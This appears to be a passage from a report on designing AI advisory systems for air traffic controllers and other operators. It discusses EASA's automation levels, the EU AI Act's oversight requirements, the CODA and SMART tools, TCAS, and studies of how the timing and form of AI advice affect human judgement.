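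At Levels 1 and 2, EASA leaves accountability where it is today, with the people using the system. This is easy to defend at Level 1B, where the controller makes every decision, but harder at Level 2B, where the controller has only partial authority and still answers for the result. EASA in effect responds by requiring more of a Level 2B system, which must share its picture of the situation with the controller and communicate well enough for the two to change plans together. If it can't, the controller is accountable for decisions they had no real opportunity to judge. EASA accepts that Level 3 would require reconsidering accountability.

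### Sharing a descent

EASA illustrates Level 2B with a pilot and an AI system that share the goal of managing an aircraft's flight profile during descent. The AI controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot handles the aircraft's attitude (the angle at which it flies) and trim and does not use the throttles.

The pilot and the AI can take over tasks from each other, but they cannot both have the same task at the same time. The AI may only perform tasks on a fixed list, which EASA calls the allocation scheme. The allocation pattern is who has which task at a given moment. At Level 2A the designer sets this pattern in advance, and at Level 2B it can change during the flight.

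The two jobs in this example affect each other, which makes them harder to divide than they look. If the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up and the AI has to respond. A pilot who doesn't know that the airbrakes are already fully out might lower the nose further and leave the AI with no way to hold the speed. Dividing the controls prevents conflicting throttle inputs, but the pilot and the AI each still need advance notice of the other's actions.

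At Level 2, a pilot who leaves the throttles to the AI must still be able to intervene in anything it does. A designer therefore has to specify the normal division of work and how the pilot can override it, including who controls the throttles after the pilot intervenes and how the pilot gives them back.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

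Article 14 does not require a person to make every decision. A Level 2 system could meet it, because the operator can step in throughout. A Level 3B system is much harder to reconcile with Article 14, because no operator is there to step in.

The original text of the Act applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

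Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to air traffic control only indirectly. Article 108 amends EU aviation law so new aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. For a controller's advisory tool, the date that matters is when those aviation rules take effect.

EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. It is meant to support AI in the areas of aviation that Article 108 covers, and to provide a framework that EASA could later extend to other areas.

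The agency then released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue explores Level 3, in which the person may be somewhere else or not present at all. It also covers more kinds of AI, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists both documents among its recent work and does not mention a second notice of proposed amendment. It also adds a Level 0 to the scale, for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with an operator or influencing decisions.

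The conference paper warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and tells authorities to ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For a controller, that depends on how much time the traffic leaves them, which is a reason to let the division of work change during a shift.

### Letting authority shift with workload

CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) is a European research project on adaptive automation, in which the system itself changes how much it does. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) sets out CODA's rules and describes how controllers helped shape them.

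The assistant has three modes. In Manual, it monitors the situation and informs the controller. In Proactive-Light, it proposes to take over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it announces that it will take over a task and does so unless the controller vetoes it. If the controller doesn't respond, the assistant therefore takes over only in Proactive-Strong.

Three measures determine the mode. The first is the amount and complexity of traffic, and the second is the load of routine tasks. The third is the controller's need for support, which CODA estimates from signs of fatigue, stress or workload, such as heart activity, eye movements and voice. CODA rates each measure as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and for the near future, and combines the two ratings into a score:

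score = *w*<sub>now</sub> × current rating + *w*<sub>soon</sub> × predicted rating,

where the two weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores counts. If it stays above a threshold for long enough, CODA moves up a mode. The threshold for moving back down is lower, for the same reason that a thermostat doesn't switch the heating on and off at exactly the same temperature.

Here is an example with invented settings. Both weights are 0.5. CODA enters Proactive-Light at a score of 2, enters Proactive-Strong at 2.75, and leaves Proactive-Strong when the score falls to 2.25. Traffic is medium now but forecast to become high, so its score is 2.5. If the other two scores are lower, CODA offers help and waits for approval. When traffic is high both now and in the forecast, the score reaches 3 and CODA can move to Proactive-Strong. Once the forecast improves to medium, the score returns to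 2.5, but CODA stays in Proactive-Strong. It returns to Proactive-Light only when current traffic is medium too.

CODA sensibly cannot enter Proactive-Strong without a reliable estimate of the controller's state, but the rule doesn't require the estimate to show any strain. In the example, a fresh and alert controller would lose tasks because of the traffic alone. A tired controller in an almost empty sector could also trigger Proactive-Strong, because CODA acts on the highest score. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Veyrié and colleagues intend the controller's state to support a move upwards when traffic or task load is also high. The designers should resolve this inconsistency before testing CODA, since taking routine work away from a drowsy controller with little to do might make them less alert.

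Veyrié and colleagues also wanted people to be able to inspect the rules. Three measures, each given one of three ratings for now and another for the near future, produce 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The team used a small decision tree to reduce these to a few if-then rules, so that CODA can give a short reason for each change in automation, such as high predicted traffic. To help tune the rules, they collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same in a given situation.

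The limits on what CODA may take over matter more than the modes. A task qualifies only if it has no direct effect on separation, has limited consequences, and remains visible to the controller, who must be able to interrupt and reverse it. Changing an aircraft's radar identification code or preparing a standard arrival route may qualify, but detecting and resolving conflicts never does. CODA leaves any flight in a suspected conflict entirely to the controller, so it could not propose the left turn for aircraft B or take over B's routine tasks.

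Whether a task is eligible depends on its purpose. A change of speed may be eligible if it is meant to smooth the flow of traffic, but not if it is meant to keep two aircraft apart. The software may not have the information to distinguish between the two. A controller might be delaying an instruction to keep an option open, or waiting for a pilot to confirm something. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that CODA cannot fully represent such plans, so the controller needs a veto even for tasks that look harmless.

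They developed the design in three workshops with 13 participants from outside the research team, including eight experienced controllers who work as instructors. The prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto a takeover. The two controllers in the last workshop found this much too short and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA started it. The second suggestion seems better, because Proactive-Strong is most likely to be active when the controller is busiest, and any fixed number of seconds may then be too short.

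Controllers also asked to see mode changes several minutes ahead and to have a CODA symbol next to anything the assistant had changed. They did not want to spend time checking its work, and they recommended using it in moderation to preserve their skills. The workshops had few participants and did not measure performance, so they can't show that CODA reduces workload or improves safety. They do show that working controllers can immediately find a veto inadequate even if it seemed adequate on paper.

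### When the pilot has to obey

Collision avoidance in aviation is an important exception to the principle that a person should always have the last word over a machine. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on board an aircraft exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will be dangerously close. If a collision threatens, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two devices coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

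Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The rule became this clear only after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002.

A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing tracks at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his display and the main telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. He noticed the conflict late and, about 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds after he began his instruction, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

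The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he didn't know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

German investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had manoeuvred against the TCAS advisory. They also blamed the international rules on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air traffic company, which had tolerated having one controller on duty at night. The following year, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow the advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

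One good reason to give TCAS priority in those last seconds is that it gets its information directly from the other aircraft, while a controller sees radar positions that may be several seconds old and then has to speak to a pilot over a shared frequency. The more important reason is that TCAS coordinates the instructions it gives to the two crews. The controller's instruction to descend would have been reasonable if the Boeing had stayed level, but it became fatal because TCAS had already instructed the Boeing's crew to descend. When two people receive coordinated instructions, one of them cannot safely override theirs unless the other finds out in time.

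TCAS doesn't fit easily into EASA's levels, which in any case apply only to systems with machine learning. The pilot usually carries out the manoeuvre, as at Level 1B, but has almost no choice about it. Despite its name, a resolution advisory is closer to an order. (On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself.)

With TCAS, responsibility moves along with authority. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. While the aircraft is departing from its clearance to follow the advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. Under EASA's Level 2B, by contrast, the AI gains some authority but the operator remains accountable throughout.

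TCAS performs one narrow task for less than a minute, using fixed rules that engineers have tested extensively, so it doesn't justify making operators obey an AI in general. Even with those limits, engineers later had to improve how it reverses its advice when one aircraft doesn't comply. A controller deciding on a turn ten minutes before a conflict has more time than a pilot facing a collision, and often has information that the software lacks. But coordination could still be a problem. If an AI gives matching advisories to controllers in two neighbouring sectors and one controller refuses, the AI should immediately withdraw or revise the other advisory.

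### Advice about the flow of traffic

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now uses AI to plan air traffic hours or days in advance. Its system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. The FAA began using it around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*).

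SMART manages the flow of traffic and does not keep aircraft apart. When the FAA says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur", it means conflicts between plans, as its *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* fact sheet explains. Airlines and the FAA often plan with different data and on different timelines, and may discover that their plans clash only when a flight is at the gate or already in the air. SMART might suggest that a flight take another route before it departs, so that fewer aircraft reach a crowded sector at once, but it would not tell a controller to turn that flight left to avoid another aircraft.

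SMART would be Level 1B on EASA's scale, since it makes recommendations and people decide. According to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), the FAA has added a step in which a team of agency specialists in Washington checks the recommendations before they reach air traffic facilities, where local controllers accept or refuse them.

Two checks are possible because the planning happens so far ahead. They could catch different errors, since the specialists can see traffic across the country, while local controllers know their own airspace. But the controllers may check less carefully if they assume the specialists have already found any problems. The right to refuse also has limits, because a new route that suits one facility can send extra aircraft through another, whose controllers then have to separate them.

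The FAA extended SMART to centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and announced on 10 November that it would use it in the airspace of all 22 en route centres. According to agency figures reported by BigGo Finance, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, out of the more than 45,000 the FAA handles. The savings are encouraging, but judging the two human checks would also require knowing how many recommendations the specialists and controllers turned down, and why.

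The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, says the FAA did not consult it on the design, testing or introduction of SMART. The union had not opposed the general idea. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reported that in April the union's president, Nick Daniels, insisted that "Humans will separate airplanes", but said controllers lacked a system to help manage the airspace "before the day even begins".

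Members of Congress also objected. According to BigGo Finance, 25 lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the deployment, and House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review it. The FAA replies that its specialists validate the recommendations, controllers have the final say, and the software cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft.

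Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had been sceptical of the FAA's AI air traffic tool, SMART, said that a conversation with the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Lawmakers had sought a pause in the Washington area alone, but the FAA instead expanded the tool nationwide (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). On 24 November, House Democrats were still asking for details of safety testing, staff training and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

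The FAA's answer is clear about who has authority over a recommendation, but it doesn't address the union's complaint about who helped to build and test the system. EASA, whose guidance doesn't apply in the United States, treats operators' involvement as part of the evidence for approval. It asks companies to involve representatives of the operators in planning, design and validation, and to document how they used the operators' input. This kind of involvement proved worthwhile in the CODA workshops, where it took working controllers to point out that five seconds was too short. If controllers had no part in testing SMART, they have less basis for deciding whether to refuse a recommendation, though that doesn't make the system unsafe.

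## Decide when the advisory appears and how the operator can question it

An operator with full authority to refuse an advisory can still be badly placed to judge it. If a controller sees the AI's proposed turn for aircraft B before looking at the traffic, they may start from that turn instead of working out their own solution and comparing the two. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which the first suggestion a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. A designer has four main choices for changing the order of events.

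| When the advisory appears | What this protects | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| At once, together with the traffic or the case | Speed, because the operator thinks the problem through once | Independent judgement |
| After the operator has committed to a judgement | Independent judgement | Time, and correct advice that comes too late to change the operator's mind |
| When the operator asks for it | Attention, because the operator controls the interruptions | Help that the operator needs but doesn't ask for |
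| Only when operator and AI disagree | Attention, in the many cases where they agree | Any chance of catching an error they share |

### Before or after a first judgement

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the first two choices in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's estimates along with each image, and the other entered a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. The radiologists who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with them, they rarely changed their diagnosis and were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. The two procedures took about the same time.

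Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once gained only marginally from it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also followed its errors. Anchoring was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, which is encouraging for air traffic control, though all 19 radiologists worked for one company.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. They also averaged 631 seconds per case, against 688 for the others,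 though this difference could be due to chance too.

The trial also showed that a physician's answers can influence the AI's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list fully overlapped with physicians' unaided answers only 3% of the time. When the AI has already seen the operator's answer, their agreement partly reflects that answer and is weaker confirmation than it appears. The software should therefore produce and store its answer before it receives the operator's.

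Committing first can also waste good advice. In a trial by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, physicians diagnosed difficult kidney cases and then saw a suggestion from GPT-5. When the physician had been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected 85 of 178 answers and left the rest wrong. Only one of 69 answers that had been right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. (The 69 appear to include cases in which the AI was right as well, so the risk from wrong advice may be higher than that figure implies.)

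In the same trial, physicians in the AI group had the right diagnosis among their top three in 25% of cases before seeing the suggestion, compared with 37% for physicians who worked without AI throughout. The two groups may simply have differed, but people may also try less hard when they know help is coming, so requiring them to enter an answer first doesn't guarantee that they have formed a judgement.

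On average, the clinical evidence favors showing advice at once. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the two came in sequence. One would expect this wherever the AI is more accurate than the operator, because anything that increases agreement with it then improves decisions. The case for having operators make their own assessment before seeing the advice is stronger where they know things the AI doesn't, as controllers often do. This order may also make AI support more acceptable to the people affected. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to AI-supported diagnosis disappeared when the physician looked at the AI's output only after making an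 independent assessment.

### Making people think

Asking for a judgement first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Medicine already used others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

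Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "forcing" designs: they had to press a button to see the suggestion, make a decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people working without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw suggestions immediately and 27% for those in the forcing designs. Forcing therefore prevented just under half of the loss in accuracy caused by wrong advice. Across all the meals, forcing made no difference (57% against 56%), so it must have reduced how much people gained from the AI's correct suggestions.

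Buçinca and colleagues also reported that people rated the designs that reduced over-reliance most the least favorably. The evidence for this is mixed. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but the slightly lower ratings they gave those designs for trust and preference could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, though. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one of them. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the forcing designs.

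Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a study of 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. What the forcing step makes people think about may matter more than the interruption. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, and combining the two exercises did not help further. In a smaller interview study, however, users found the "what if" questions more helpful.

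Designers should therefore measure errors as well as ask operators which prompts they like. They should also use such prompts sparingly, because a controller who has to answer the same question before every turn will soon answer it without thinking.

### Advice on request

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), the team behind the earlier face-matching experiments, studied the timing of the advice in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They ran three preregistered experiments, recording their plans in advance. Participants again judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from software that was right 92.5% of the time.

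In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs. The software's verdict appeared immediately for half of the pairs, and for the other half people could press a key to see it, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People did slightly better with the automatic verdict when the software was right and somewhat better with advice on request when it was wrong, though the second difference was not significant.

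People agreed with the verdict more often when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically. This makes sense because people ask when they are unsure, which also makes it hard for them to spot a mistake. Advice on request protected them from wrong verdicts only on the pairs where they didn't ask for it.

The second experiment, with 77 people, always displayed the verdict but sometimes showed a score for how similar the faces were only if participants asked for it. They asked on 13% of pairs, and accuracy again hardly changed. This time, people who asked were less likely to follow the verdict, apparently because they already doubted it. When the verdict was correct, they did worse than people who hadn't asked. Requests for an answer and requests for more information seem to come from different kinds of doubt, so logging them separately would help designers understand what operators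 are struggling with.

A controller may need to hear from a pilot before deciding, and advice can make it harder to wait. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which access to AI advice sharply reduced how often people withheld judgement. This happened both when people could request the advice and, in an experiment with 853 people, when it appeared automatically. Paying for correct answers made people with advice more accurate but did not restore their willingness to say they didn't know.

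The system could also decide when help is useful. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance did not improve performance on average. It worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain. He proposed showing assistance only when clinicians are unsure. This would spare them many interruptions, but it would not help a clinician who is confident and wrong.

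### Advice only on disagreement

Kokje and colleagues' last experiment covers that case. Its 86 participants judged 40 pairs without help and 40 with the verdict shown. For another 40, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer. They could then change their answer, and did so 44% of the time. These are the errors per 1,000 pairs, calculated from the published percentages.

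| | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same error as the software, so saw no verdict | – | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

Accuracy was 92.3% when the verdict was on display and 93.2% when advice appeared only on disagreement. Both were better than unaided judgement, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The 93.2% is slightly above the software's own 92.5%, too small a margin to establish that people and software together outperform either alone.

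When the AI was wrong, people made more errors with disagreement-only advice (28 against 21, a significant difference), even though advice after a first judgement is supposed to help most in those cases. Kokje and colleagues attribute this to cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake, so no warning appeared, and show that the design does better once those cases are left out. That comparison is too generous to the design, because it removes pairs that people found hard from the disagreement-only condition but keeps them in the other. The design did help when the AI was right, because people who had already agreed with it had no chance to change a correct answer.

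Each condition included only three wrong verdicts per participant, none of the participants were experts, and each pair had just two possible answers. A conflict between aircraft has many solutions, so a disagreement-only system for controllers would need a definition of disagreement. Interrupting a controller who plans to climb B just because the software recommends a turn would make little sense. One option is to show an advisory only when the controller's plan would leave too little separation. The system would also need to have the plan before the pilot receives it, and a controller who gives instructions by radio may not have entered anything. When no advisory appears, a small mark could show the controller that the software has checked the plan and not missed it.

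### One answer, several options or evidence

A single recommendation is the quickest advice to read and act on. A ranked list shows alternatives, which helps when the operator has a reason to avoid the first choice. But the options may all contain the same mistake, as when three proposed turns are all based on an outdated flight path. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI offered four substitutes for each meal. When it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, all four replaced the wrong ingredient. In the study by Shi and colleagues, seeing three of the AI's candidate answers likewise made participants do worse on the questions it got wrong.

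In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach called evaluative AI. The operator leads the search for a solution, and the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer without having to recommend one. A controller considering a turn for B would see how much separation a left or a right turn would leave. If the controller then considered climbing A, the display might show a third aircraft at the new level.

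Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested this in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), with a system that presented evidence for and against each hypothesis. People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with this system than when they received a recommendation or only an explanation. They also rejected correct answers slightly more often than people who received a recommendation. The participants were not trained operators deciding under time pressure, so the result supports trying the method with controllers but doesn't show that it would work for them.

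Evaluative AI also has drawbacks. The operator may never think of the best option, comparing evidence takes time, and the evidence can be as wrong as a recommendation. If the AI is usually right, withholding its conclusion also deprives the operator of useful information. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which partial solutions from an AI reduced reliance on wrong answers, but complete solutions reduced it more. One sensible compromise is to show the evidence first and let the operator open the recommendation with one click.

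### Questioning a flight planner

NASA has studied what happens when operators can also question the advice and change what it is based on. The work began with a plan to fly airliners with one pilot, supported by automation and an operator on the ground. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes six experiments. By the fourth, dispatchers and pilots liked the ground station, but some distrusted its tool for choosing an alternative airport. One relied on personal judgement instead, explaining, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing".

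The researchers then turned to crew resource management, aviation's method for getting crews to work well together. It inspired NASA's three principles for teaming with automation: transparency, two-way communication and operator-directed execution. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues built these principles into the ground station.

Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill. The operator calls a "play", one of 13 prepared plans, and a checklist shows which tasks belong to the operator and which to the automation. The planner ranks possible airports and displays the factors behind the ranking, such as flying time, fuel, risk and distance to medical care. In the researchers' example, it recommends Cheyenne, where a trauma centre is 3 miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is further from the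 runway. The operator can ask about an airport not on the list, or move sliders to change how much each factor counts and request a new ranking. Once everyone involved agrees on an airport, the operator sends the route to the pilot.

A simplified version with invented scores shows what the sliders do. Let Cheyenne score 5 out of 10 for flying time and 9 for medical care, and Denver 9 and 4. If medical care has weight *w* and flying time has the remaining 1 − *w*, then

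Cheyenne = 5(1 − *w*) + 9*w* and Denver = 9(1 − *w*) + 4*w*.

With *w* = 0.7, Cheyenne scores 7.8 and Denver 5.5. The two tie at *w* = 4/9, or about 0.44, and Denver wins below that. The operator can see that Cheyenne is a fairly robust choice because the weight has to drop that far before the ranking changes. If moving the slider slightly had reversed the ranking, the choice would deserve more thought.

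Four dispatchers and two pilots used the station for two 50-minute sessions, one with the teaming features and one without. In each session, they followed up to 30 aircraft and handled about six diversions. All six preferred the version with the features. On a nine-point scale, their confidence that they had chosen suitable airports was 7.8 with the features and 6.3 without.

Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, recorded what the operators did in the same sessions. With the features, operators reported lower workload but took 101 seconds instead of 64 to make each change of flight plan. They looked at the planner for 54 seconds per change instead of 28, and at displays other than the planner and the traffic map for 10 seconds instead of 16. The last difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It could mean that operators no longer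 needed to hunt for information, or that they checked the planner less against other sources.

Nobody measured whether the extra 37 seconds led to better decisions, so it is unclear whether the higher confidence was justified. Five of the six operators changed the weight on distance for a fire in the lavatory. In each of the other events where anyone moved a slider, only one or two operators did. When nearly everyone makes the same correction, the designer should probably change the preset weights. In their slides on the study, Brandt, Russell and colleagues listed other faults: operators did not always understand the goal of a play, the station made too many spoken announcements, and it offered only a limited ability to suggest alternatives.

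In the last experiment, 12 airline pilots tried the tools in the cockpit. The pilots preferred the teaming version, but Battiste and colleagues found no differences in situation awareness, workload or trust. The experiments make a good case that operators want to question an advisory and can learn to do so in a few hours, but they haven't yet shown that operators reject more wrong advisories as a result.

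Adjustable weights also carry a risk that the NASA studies did not test. An operator can keep moving the sliders until a favorite airport ranks first, and then treat the result as a second opinion. Keeping the original ranking on the screen would make the effect of those adjustments harder to overlook.

### Choosing by the time available

When only seconds remain, the system should present a single action that the operator can carry out immediately. The operator has no time to compare options or question the advisory, so designers and operators must settle beforehand when to follow such advisories. Collision-avoidance advisories, which pilots must obey, are the extreme case.

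With two or three minutes left, the controller has time for a short pause to form their own judgement, but pausing soon becomes dangerous. Suppose aircraft B, flying at 460 knots, must be 5 miles to one side of its track by the time it would have reached the crossing point. B covers 7.7 miles a minute, and its sideways movement is the distance flown multiplied by the sine of the angle of turn. Ignoring the time needed to speak to the pilot and start the turn, B needs a turn of about 13 degrees with three minutes left, 19 degrees with two, and 41 degrees with one. Waiting 30 seconds adds 2 or 3 degrees to the turn if three minutes remain. If only one minute remains, the same wait leaves B less than 4 miles to fly, so no turn can move it 5 miles sideways in time.

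A reasonable design for this case would immediately alert the controller to the two aircraft and their predicted closest distance, without proposing a solution. If the controller enters a plan, the software checks it and warns the controller only if it is unsafe. If the controller asks for help, or enters nothing within about 15 seconds, the software shows a single proposal with its predicted separation. When less than two minutes remain, the proposal should appear with the alert. These numbers are starting points and need testing in simulator trials, as CODA's five-second veto shows.

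With an hour to decide, a dispatcher planning around a storm or a physician with a stable patient has time to work independently first. The operator records a judgement and the main reason for it, while the software stores its own answer. The system then shows both, with evidence for and against each option, and the operator can change the weights or add information the software lacked. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' study needed only about 11 minutes per case for a similar exchange. If the operator and the AI still disagree, the system should suggest asking a colleague, because the radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis first were less inclined to ask.

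## Decide how closely advisories should match the operator's own solutions

Conformance is how closely an advisory matches the solution the operator would have chosen. If a controller plans to turn aircraft B left and then sees the AI propose the same turn, the controller has little more to think about. If the AI proposes climbing aircraft A instead, the controller has to make sure the new level is free and then decide whether the AI has found something better or missed something. Designers can increase conformance by training the software on operators' past decisions, or they can ignore it and have the software look for the best solution by a fixed measure, such as the shortest detour.

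### Why familiar advice is attractive

Air traffic controllers have rejected conflict-resolution software. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, attributes part of this resistance to a mismatch in how people and programs solve problems. For example, a program might always choose the shortest route, while a controller prefers to put two aircraft on diverging headings because that guarantees separation.

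According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), optimised manoeuvres also often look erratic or robotic to controllers, who expect tidy headings and standard traffic flows, and they are harder to express in standard radio phrases. Designers could in principle penalise odd-looking manoeuvres, but a formula for what looks natural to a controller is very hard to write.

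Controllers don't all prefer the same solutions, however. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers, some of which found that controllers mostly change headings, and others that they mostly change flight levels. Local rules and the structure of the airspace may explain some of this difference. Designers can't learn these preferences from students. In one experiment the survey describes, undergraduates with three hours of training chose level changes 72% of the time and heading changes 9%.

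Westin sets two conditions for personalising advice. Operators must differ from one another, since otherwise one model would suit everybody. Each operator must also be fairly consistent, so that there is a style to copy.

### When controllers reject their own solutions

The European project MUFASA avoided the difficulty of modelling controllers by recording them instead. Westin describes how 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of two and a half years' experience, first solved a series of short conflicts by hand. The researchers had rotated each traffic scene to make four versions and renamed the aircraft entry and exit points so that nobody would recognise it.

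About three weeks later, the same controllers worked through the scenes again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half came from a colleague who had solved it differently, such as by choosing the other aircraft or turning the same one the other way. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory.

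The controllers accepted 192 of 256 replays of their own solutions (75.0%) and 145 of 256 replays of their colleagues' (56.6%). They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9, and rated them higher. They told the researchers afterwards that they hadn't recognised the replays. But they still rejected their own solutions a quarter of the time.

The experiment shows that controllers accept familiar advice more readily, but not whether such advice leads to better decisions, because every advisory solved the conflict and the researchers had told the controllers so. A high acceptance rate may not mean that controllers approve of the advice. They accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, a gap about as large as the one between advisories that matched their own solutions and those that matched their colleagues'. Westin suspects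 that controllers under time pressure didn't fully evaluate the advisories.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, investigated why people would reject their own solutions. They had 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, solve the same right-angle conflict four times, mixed in with other scenes to disguise the repetition. Seven consistently steered the aircraft they had chosen behind the other one, four consistently steered it in front, and three did each twice. Their individual instructions were less predictable, with only three consistently turning the same aircraft to the right. A controller can therefore have a settled plan, such as passing behind, but carry it out in several ways. A replay copies only one of those ways, and it may look wrong on a day when the controller would have used another.

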